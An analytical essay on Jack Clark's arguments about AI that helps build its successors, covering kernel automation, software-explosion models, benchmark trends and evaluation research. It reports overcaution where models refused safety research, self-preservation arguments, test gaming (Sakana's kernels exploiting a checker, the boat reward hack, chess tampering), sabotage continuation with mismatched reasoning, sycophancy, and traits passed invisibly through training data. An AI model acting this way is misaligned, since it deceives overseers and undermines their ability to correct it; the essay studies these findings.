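# Jack Clark on AI that helps build its successors

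## Who Jack Clark is, and his writing on automated AI research before October 2025

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, he comes from Brighton in England, has a background in the humanities, reported on technology for Bloomberg, and was policy director at OpenAI before Anthropic. Since early 2025 he has argued, with growing insistence, that AI systems are beginning to help build their successors, and that much of the coming risk lies there. His company trains and sells such systems, so he sees the work up close and also has a stake in how people judge it.

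### How a model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model predicts text well. Researchers write the software that does this and prepare the text. They run many small experiments, each changing one thing, such as the mix of data or the shape of the network, to find out which changes are worth paying for at full size. The full training run then takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, while engineers watch for faults and repair them. Further training on narrower material teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Testers measure the result, and their findings help researchers plan the next model, the successor.

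Much of AI research is routine work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, described the field's normal method as a loop in which researchers enlarge part of a working system, see what breaks, fix it, and enlarge the system again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Between them, researchers clean data, launch experiments, vary settings and debug. Many of these jobs take a person a few hours, and they are natural candidates for an AI to take over first because a researcher can describe them in a message and check the results. Deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing time, a judgement researchers call research taste, is harder to hand over.

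The argument depends heavily on how much of the work AI does. In *partial contribution*, AI does some of the work on the next model while people direct it. *Automated AI R&D* (research and development, here the research and engineering that produce new models) begins when an AI system could train its own successor with no human involved. *Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating process in which each system designs and builds a better one. A company can use AI heavily in partial contribution and still need its researchers every day. A system that trained a successor no better than itself would have automated AI R&D without starting recursive self-improvement.

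The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed every human at intellectual tasks could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

### AI-written kernels, February 2025

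Clark's 2025 newsletters start with something much more modest than Good's machine, AI that writes code for graphics chips. In *Import AI 400*, published on 17 February, Clark (2025) discussed GPU kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on the chip, under the heading "AI bootstrapping is definitely here". Faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware, so an AI that writes good kernels makes its successor cheaper to train.

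Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, into a loop with a checking program. The model wrote a kernel, the checker analysed it and composed a new prompt, and the model tried again. After fifteen minutes, the loop had produced an improved kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Clark was struck that an advance in reasoning models had sped up kernel programming, which looked like a separate field. He grouped the result with cases of AI improving chip designs and generating training data for other models.

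In the same item he defined recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI is smart enough to develop its own successor, and wrote that the field had not reached it. This definition is closer to automated AI R&D as defined above. He also used "recursive" for any case of AI improving part of the technology that AI depends on, which makes partial contributions sound greater than they are.

A week later, in *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) discussed a bigger claim from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. Sakana had built the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated model code written in the PyTorch library into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. The system then evolved variants of each kernel, logged them, and combined the optimised ones. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own. Clark expected work of this kind to compound, with smarter systems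 designing better kernels and so making their successors quicker to train. He predicted that at least one AI-optimised CUDA kernel would be widely used by the end of 2025.

Sakana's headline figure did not hold up. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers, and some of the kernels were fast because they were not doing the work. Clark said so in the same item, and connected it with another story in that issue, about reasoning models that tampered with a chess program when they were losing to it. He credited the finding to a Twitter user, though the sentence he quoted also appears word for word in Sakana's own statement. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a report on the technology site Hackster, reproduces that statement, in which Sakana admits to further exploits in the test's tasks, apologises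 and promises a revision.

It was an easy mistake to make. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published ten days before Clark's item, describes a similar accident. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, threw out one kernel that ran implausibly fast. The researchers believed the kernel had been given memory that still held the correct answer from the reference solution.

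In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of Sakana's method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual test for AI-written kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times once they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited these flaws had shown gains of 50 to 120 times, similar to the speedups Sakana originally announced. On the team's own stricter test, which varied the inputs and starting conditions, the best kernels reached 2.5 times PyTorch's default speed on the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Gains were smaller on the backward pass, the extra calculation that training requires, which matters most for making a successor. The Sakana AI web page that once announced the AI CUDA Engineer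 now carries the later paper's title and abstract.

The 1.49 figure comes from a new run, so it does not directly correct the claim of 10 to 100. It is still the better guide to what such a system could do in 2025, which was useful but modest. Clark returned to kernels in 2026, as one item in a much larger body of evidence. He listed issue 401 without the correction and said that kernels suit automation because their results are easy to verify. Sakana's trouble suggests that this is only partly true, since speed was easy to measure but the company needed months of further work to check that a fast kernel was also correct.

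### The software explosion paper

Clark's fullest discussion of automated AI research before October 2025 was in *Import AI 406*, published on 31 March 2025. He wrote about *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI R&D has been automated and consider what would happen next. A software intelligence explosion would be accelerating AI progress from better algorithms alone, with no additional computing hardware.

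Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, and they improve the software further. But the easy improvements run out, and each new one takes more effort than the last. The paper expresses the balance between these two effects as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but if r is below 1 it slows down even when AI does all the research.

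A worked illustration shows why 1 is the dividing line. Assume that the rate of research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, and that effort arrives twice as fast. The time for one doubling, as a fraction of the time for the previous one, is

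2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.5 this comes to 0.79, so each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. At r = 0.7 it comes to 1.35, so each takes about 35% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, roughly the pace that Forethought gives for AI software today, then ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take a little over two years at r = 1.5 and nearly 27 years at r = 0.7. But r may not stay constant, and it should fall as software nears whatever limit the hardware sets.

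Based on the record of fields such as computer vision and language models, Forethought estimates that r could well be above 1, meaning the feedback could outpace the diminishing returns. If so, Clark reported, software might be doubling in efficiency every few days or faster soon after automation.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. A laboratory that multiplied its researchers a thousandfold without buying hardware would have a thousand times as many proposals but the same number of chips to test them on. The historical record cannot easily settle the matter, because research staff and computing power grew together, and an estimate of r may attribute to researchers some progress that came from additional chips. More efficient software and better researchers would partly ease the shortage, since each experiment would need less computing power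 and fewer would be wasted. But some effects appear only in very large models, and finding them takes a very large run.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by one of the authors, estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. It gives only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. Those are large numbers by ordinary standards, but well short of what Good described.

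Clark concluded that automating AI research ought to be possible, at least within what he called the "cone of progress" that current research occupies. AI research happens in software, so experiments produce results quickly. Researchers can also run many kinds of experiments in parallel, varying network designs, settings or data. People could now delegate tasks to models acting as agents, and the tasks these agents could finish were getting harder and longer. He also pointed to earlier examples he had covered, including AI that wrote kernels and AI that discovered new network designs.

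These are decent reasons to expect AI to do the work, but they tell us almost nothing about r. Someone could accept all of them, believe that r is 0.7, and expect a laboratory that runs itself to jump ahead once and then slow down. Clark was relying on Forethought for the claim that progress would accelerate, and in all the earlier examples AI had contributed only part of the work.

Clark went further than the paper on policy. Forethought wanted developers to measure their software progress and disclose it to third parties, to test how much a model could contribute to AI R&D before training it and before deploying it, and to set a limit on acceleration that they would not exceed without precautions. Clark thought the field was already "broadly ungovernable" and would speed up so much that governing it would require AI systems that think at least as fast as those training their own successors.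 This bleak remedy works only if people can trust the AI that does the governing, and that trust is hardest to establish when models are changing quickly.

In a later issue that spring, Clark covered PaperBench, an OpenAI test of whether models can replicate published AI research, and suggested that it might give a "warning shot" before a software explosion. On 9 June, in *Import AI 415*, Clark (2025) reported that Stanford researchers had set out only to generate training data for kernel-writing models and were surprised by how readily AI produced better kernels. The researchers published while their results were still very preliminary.

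### One risk among several

Clark did not claim in any of this that AI building AI was the most important danger. He published no ranking of dangers, and he wrote about several that spring. The essay that opens Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, is about how hard it is to work on AI policy for people who think the technology could end the world. It imagines an earnest young expert telling an overloaded official that developers are playing Russian roulette with civilisation. The expert doesn't mention successors built by AI, and says the developers keep playing because of "scaling laws combined with market incentives": models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and companies profit by supplying both.

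In the same issue, Clark expresses more immediate alarm about biology. He covers a test of practical virology on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. He concludes that "we should be sweating nervously".

Clark's economic expectations were also modest. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, recorded on 28 March, three days before issue 406 came out, Cowen asked him how fast the American economy would be growing in ten years. Clark gave 3% as his low case and 5% as his high one, against a current rate that Cowen put at about 2.2%. Cowen said that he heard 20% and 30% "all the time", and thought such figures absurd. Clark expected AI to create a very fast-growing but small part of the economy, while large sectors such as healthcare would adopt it slowly. He also thought the physical world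 would slow growth, because AI developers who move from software to machines run into thousands of small problems that add up, as the makers of self-driving cars had found. He mentioned a new paper on robot hands with a success rate of about 60%, probably the one that issue 406 reports at 62.3% on a grasping task.

A software explosion can happen alongside 4% economic growth, at least for a while, because AI research takes place on computers and most of the activity measured in national accounts doesn't. Clark told Cowen that he would be wrong if AI made physical production grow at a high compounding rate, for instance by building and automating factories.

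Clark said that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again with his estimate of 3 to 5%. The year before, for example, people at Anthropic had predicted in writing that Claude would soon do most of the company's coding. By March 2025 it was on the way to doing so, roughly on schedule, but he told Cowen that the staff still found it surprising.

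## The October 2025 speech and the dispute over it

In October 2025 Clark spoke at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California, and on 13 October he published the text as issue 431 of Import AI. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called current AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". He discussed AI that helps build its successor in a few short paragraphs, well past the halfway point. The day after publication, a White House adviser attacked Anthropic over the essay, and much of the argument that followed was about the company's motives.

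### The steps of the argument

Clark begins by arguing from the strong track record of adding computing power. In 2012 he watched a neural network win the ImageNet image-recognition contest with more data and computing power than anyone had used before. Then AlphaGo beat the best human Go player after playing for the equivalent of thousands of years, and OpenAI released its first GPT models. After a decade of this, he sees no technical obstacle to much more capable systems, as long as developers keep supplying the resources. He said that the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

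He also says that developers grow these systems more than they make them. Developers set up the conditions, and the resulting system is more complicated than anything they could have designed. They learn what it does by testing it afterwards.

An AI system sometimes does the wrong thing very well, and Clark's example is an agent playing a boat-racing video game. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about it in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The agent had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries things and receives a score. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points. The agent found a barrel worth a high score and kept circling back through it, bouncing off walls and setting itself on fire, and never reached the finishing line.

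Clark said there is no difference between that boat and a language model trained on some confusing measure of helpfulness. When a friend in a manic episode says he is leaving for Antarctica, Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a model may tell him he is absolutely right. As some evidence of this tendency, the same issue of the newsletter reports a study from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which eleven models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

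Clark also said that signs of situational awareness, a model's apparent knowledge that it is an AI or is being tested, had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He cited the system card, the report on a model's tests that Anthropic publishes at release. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, later measured situational awareness for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In their simulated research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. The figures for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, were 12.7% and 17.1%, so the trend is not simply upward.

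Clark then turns to AI that helps build its successors, which he introduces as "another reason" for his fear. He says AI was useless for AI development roughly four years earlier and sped up programmers slightly roughly two years earlier. By October 2025, he says, the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He says this is not yet self-improving AI. It matches what the previous section called partial contribution.

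Clark offered little data for the stage at which he placed the field. He named two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and said that AI was starting to write "non-trivial chunks of code" for the tools and training systems behind later models. He didn't say how much code, or how much faster the work went. He also gave no way to measure the stages, so a sceptic who placed the field one stage lower could not have checked who was right. Clark asked where things would be in one or two years but did not answer until his 60% forecast of May 2026.

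### From helping to wanting

Clark worries about what a coding assistant might come to want, not merely that it writes part of a training system. He told the audience that the system now beginning to design its successor is also increasingly self-aware, and so "will surely eventually be prone to thinking", independently of people, about how it might want to be designed. He admitted that no system does this today, but said he could not rule it out for the future.

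"Surely" is a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out." The weaker claim is true, but it is also true of many things that never happen. The only reason Clark gives for the stronger claim is situational awareness, and a model can detect a test without having any view about later models.

To shape its successor to its own ends, a model would need a consistent preference about what later models should be like. It would also have to get that preference past the people who check its work and into the next model. The stages show only that models have a growing opportunity to do this.

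### Traits that pass through training data

Experiments on subliminal learning bear on whether a model could pass a leaning to the next one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), by Nief and colleagues, describes the basic set-up, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. The numbers contain no mention of cats, but the student sometimes picks the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

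Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so someone checking the training data for signs of it would have found none, or signs of the opposite.

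Developers train models on the output of other models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists such synthetic data among the training material. A trait might therefore pass down more than one generation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this over ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on number sequences that the first had generated, and repeated the step. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the model without this training never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the team removed the system prompt, the standing instruction they had used in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Measurements of their internal activity still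 showed a leaning towards owls on every question, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed it. The team ran three chains of models and chose the starting teachers for two of them because more of their output passed the filter, and the trait could fade faster with other teachers.

Every student in that experiment started as a copy of the same model. A new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in size, data and design, and the effect is much weaker when it does. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every untreated control. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between two model families with different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median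 gain of 2.5 points. That is still well above chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, though earlier work had suggested it might be.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning survives the kind of training that produces a new model. LoRA is a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original model fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted the whole model instead. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they adjusted the whole of a 160-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

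In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the preference, and the teacher model was not trying to pass anything on. The results make accidental inheritance plausible, especially between closely related models. Deliberately steering a successor would require something more, and developers check for that directly in their audits.

### Sabotage and self-preference

Souly and colleagues had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company. The tasks included reducing a model's self-preservation or changing its values, and in some versions that model was the assistant itself. The team found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview refused a lot of the work. Sometimes they objected that an AI should not take part in its own training without human approval, which is the answer a safety researcher would hope for. At other times they openly argued that a model's self-preservation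 was valid and worth keeping, which is closer to Clark's worry. Telling the assistant that the work concerned another model did not change the overall refusal rate, which suggests that the models were objecting to the research more than protecting themselves.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round of tests, with 297 scenarios and newer models. The testers again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused. The testers also gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible output. Claude Opus 4.7 never continued it. By July 2026, Anthropic was publishing AISI results, obtained with revised methods, of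 13.6% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% (2 of 1,482 cases) for Opus 5. The rate varies between models and does not steadily rise or fall with capability.

When asked, all of the models can tell the tests from real work, which makes these results less reassuring. A model inclined to sabotage might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and AISI makes this point about its own results.

Favouritism would matter even without sabotage, because developers now use models to grade the output that trains other models. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic checked whether its models gave transcripts higher marks when told that Claude had written them. The difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

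The evidence closest to Clark's worry is that, by mid-2026, a model would say how it wanted to be designed if someone asked. In forced choices, Anthropic found Opus 5 37 percentage points more willing than the average of other models to let a user have a worse answer in exchange for input into its successor's development. When Opus 5 could edit the document that sets out its intended values, it usually strengthened the commitments to safety, but it made those commitments depend on the reasons behind them and gave itself somewhat more room for its own ethical judgement.

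The model's requests were mild. It asked to be consulted and left human oversight in place, and it almost never accepted more than a brief annoyance to people in exchange for what it wanted. It also warned that training may have produced its answers, which is a fair caution about all such interviews. The tendency has not kept growing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model chose benefits for itself over helpfulness less often than most earlier models did, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the equivalent results for its successor. But in the September card Anthropic did raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests that had nothing to do with successors.

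### Forcing companies to publish

Clark then advised the experts in the room to talk less about how AI might go wrong, and the first topic he listed was self-improving AI. He wanted them to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also told them about a relative by marriage, a schoolteacher, who had dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car that would not move.

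Clark wants the public to force AI companies to disclose more. In his view, people who worry about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, those who worry about mental health and child safety should force them to monitor for harm and share what they find, and those who worry about misaligned systems should force them to publish details about this problem. He expects some kind of crisis, which would make it easier for politicians to justify drastic measures, and he wants companies to be sharing this information before then.

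Clark's proposal is modest for someone so frightened. His examples include nothing about how much AI speeds up AI research, the data most important to his argument, although Forethought had already called for disclosure of that kind.

### Regulatory capture and self-interest

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied to Clark's post on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him saying Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, here by supporting rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House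 Target*, wrote that the frustration had been building for months, so the speech prompted the attack but was not its main cause.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, had defended the company. Amodei had by then rebutted Sacks's claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

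Agreeing with the administration does not answer the point about startups. Clark conceded part of that point two months later in *Import AI 437* (Clark, 2025), where he wrote that most people in AI policy, himself included, have little idea how much it costs to comply with their proposals. He pointed to European labelling rules that had taken up thousands of hours at companies such as Ikea. But in the speech he asks for data from companies like Anthropic, and a law could exempt small firms from that without losing much.

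In 2026 the objection took a new form, because Anthropic issued further warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. In April Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, citing a large increase in its capabilities, and offered it to a few partners for cyber defence. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, noted that AISI's tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's September reassessment make that doubt seem outdated.

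In June, Anthropic faced a harder case involving AI that helps build its successors. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the original card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models in a way users would not see. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could accelerate their own development. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic therefore had both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the restriction, and an outsider could not tell which had been decisive. Two days after release, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described that passage as covering an "initial version" of the safeguards.

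Anthropic's self-interest gives it a motive to exaggerate, but a motive does not show that anyone has exaggerated. Withholding a model also costs the company sales, and some of the evidence comes from a government institute, though the institute is only partly independent because it relies on Anthropic for early access. The objection is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's unsupported word. It is also a good reason to want what Clark proposed, since people who distrust a company's account of its own models have the most to gain from making it publish the data.

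### The word "creature"

Other critics object to the way Clark describes the technology. He accused some people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool, but serious researchers hold that view for other reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which is not a reply to the speech, argues that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It also argues that picturing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. Clark's word "creature" encourages that picture. He also made disagreement sound like denial by telling his listeners that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose". Ingram, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, remarked that Clark nevertheless reached no firm conclusion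 about imminent danger.

When he published the speech, Clark added a note saying that whether AI systems are really sentient is "not load-bearing at all" for him. Behaviour that looks like self-awareness frightens him, even if it is only play-acting, because nobody can fully explain or predict it. The boat example supports this view, since the boat needed no inner life to ruin the race. His passage about successors is harder to reconcile with the note, because there he reasons from self-awareness to wanting. The argument still works if "want" means only a consistent tendency that affects the model's work, which the audits can test for. That reading makes the argument less eerie and gives even less support for his word "surely".

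### Co-improvement

In December 2025 two researchers at Meta proposed a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Weston and Foerster (2025) call AI that improves itself without people "fraught with danger" and argue that developers should build AI to do research with humans. People and AI would together choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and work on safety methods. Developers would write tests of how well a model collaborates on research and train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding.

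The two researchers claim that this would be faster as well as safer, because humans and AI are currently good at different things. But they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. They accept that success would probably lead to a superintelligent system that can improve itself, though people would have had more chances to steer along the way.

Clark called it a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. The paper reminded him of a scene in the television series *The Wire* in which a rising criminal tells a security guard, "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". He suggested that perhaps the researchers could see automated AI R&D coming, which he now described as "likely imminent", and were turning their anxiety into a position paper, but he gave no argument for this.

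One objection comes from the paper itself. If people and AI together are faster than AI alone, a company in a hurry has a reason to keep its researchers involved. But once the researchers slow the work down, keeping them means working more slowly than competitors that don't, and nothing in the proposal would make a company do that.

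## The May 2026 forecast from public evidence

In his October speech Clark asked where AI that helps build AI would stand in a year or two. He answered on 4 May 2026 in issue 455 of Import AI, *Automating AI Research*, putting the chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He did not expect it in 2026, and said he would put the figure for 2027 at 30% if pushed. He called the conclusion reluctant and based it mainly on public material, such as research papers and the products AI companies were selling.

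### What Clark predicted

Early in the essay, Clark describes the event as the arrival of a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end as the arrival of a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". Both versions concern what a system can do, so the forecast could come true at a company that still employs all its researchers. But a model could train a successor by rerunning its developer's existing recipe with more data, and few people would say that it had taken over the research. The word "plausibly" also leaves room for dispute, since no company is likely to let a system spend a full training budget unsupervised just to find out whether it can build a successor.

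Clark thinks that within a year or two, a model well below the frontier could train its successor from start to finish. He expects this to happen before a frontier model can do the same, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

Clark also thinks that if automated AI R&D has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach will have shown a fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent something to get past it. Naming a condition is useful, but the inference is too strong, because a chip shortage or government intervention could delay the event without any deficiency in the approach. His forecast also fits badly with such a sharp cut-off. By his numbers, if the event has not happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%. That gives him no obvious reason to think it very unlikely in 2029.

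### The tests

Most of Clark's evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. Four of them cover parts of an AI researcher's job.

| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier score | Latest score Clark cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix problems that users reported in real software projects | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
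| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Get the code from a published paper running and answer questions about its output | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past contests from the website Kaggle | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small open model to do better on a given test | None cited | 25–28% (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for human work |

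SWE-Bench and CORE-Bench are now saturated, meaning models score too high on them to be compared usefully. Clark discusses CORE-Bench under a heading about implementing entire scientific papers, which overstates what it tests. The model receives the paper's code and has to install the right libraries, run the code and find the answers in the results. Researchers would gladly hand off this tedious work, but it is much easier than writing the experiment from a description.

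PostTrainBench is the benchmark closest to building a successor, and the one where models were furthest behind people. An agent gets one of four small models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tries to raise its score on one of seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health. The result is compared with the score of the version that the small model's own developer trained to follow instructions. Clark says AI achieves about half the uplift that human researchers do, but the figures he gives are final scores rather than gains. If the untrained models scored 10%, for example, the agents would have added 15 to 18 points and the people 41, so the agents' gain would be between 37% and 44% of the human gain. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, because they could train for a single test while the developers had to make a model that was good at many things.

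The other main piece of evidence is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person twelve hours.

Clark lists how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it half the time: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. This is a 1,440-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings in roughly four years. He then says people can trust AI systems to work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. His figures do not support this, since the longest tasks he lists would take a person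 about 12 hours, and the model fails half of them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples on METR's chart are not equal gains in ability. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This helps Clark's case, because the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly in the easier range, while the ninefold jump in 2025 came in the range where the same multiple is harder to achieve.

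The trend continued after May. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on a new suite of longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Clark had cited Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

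It is hard to say how far off that was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines what happens if METR's estimates of human working time are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

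### From test scores to the whole job

Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws, and he asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. This is a good answer to flaws that differ from test to test, because a few wrong answers in one test's marking scheme and some leaked solutions to another are unlikely to raise every score together. But it doesn't help with a flaw that all of these tests share, which is that someone has already decided what the task is and a computer can score the result.

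Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Designers set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what people do, and they often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, therefore gave models tasks from their own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

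Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says easy checking helps both in training and when the model is working. During training, the developer can automatically reward the model for right answers. When the model is working, it can write its own tests, see what fails and keep fixing it for as long as someone pays for the computing. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. In March 2026 he guessed that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, models had a 50% horizon of somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times the horizon estimated from METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

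Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how Greenblatt had tried this himself, giving the same set-up two very large software projects and one hard AI research problem. On each software project, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. The research problem was to improve something experts had already optimised, and there the models made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. These are one person's estimates from three projects, but they are about as direct a comparison as anyone has made, and they suggest that a forecast based on software tests will give too early a date.

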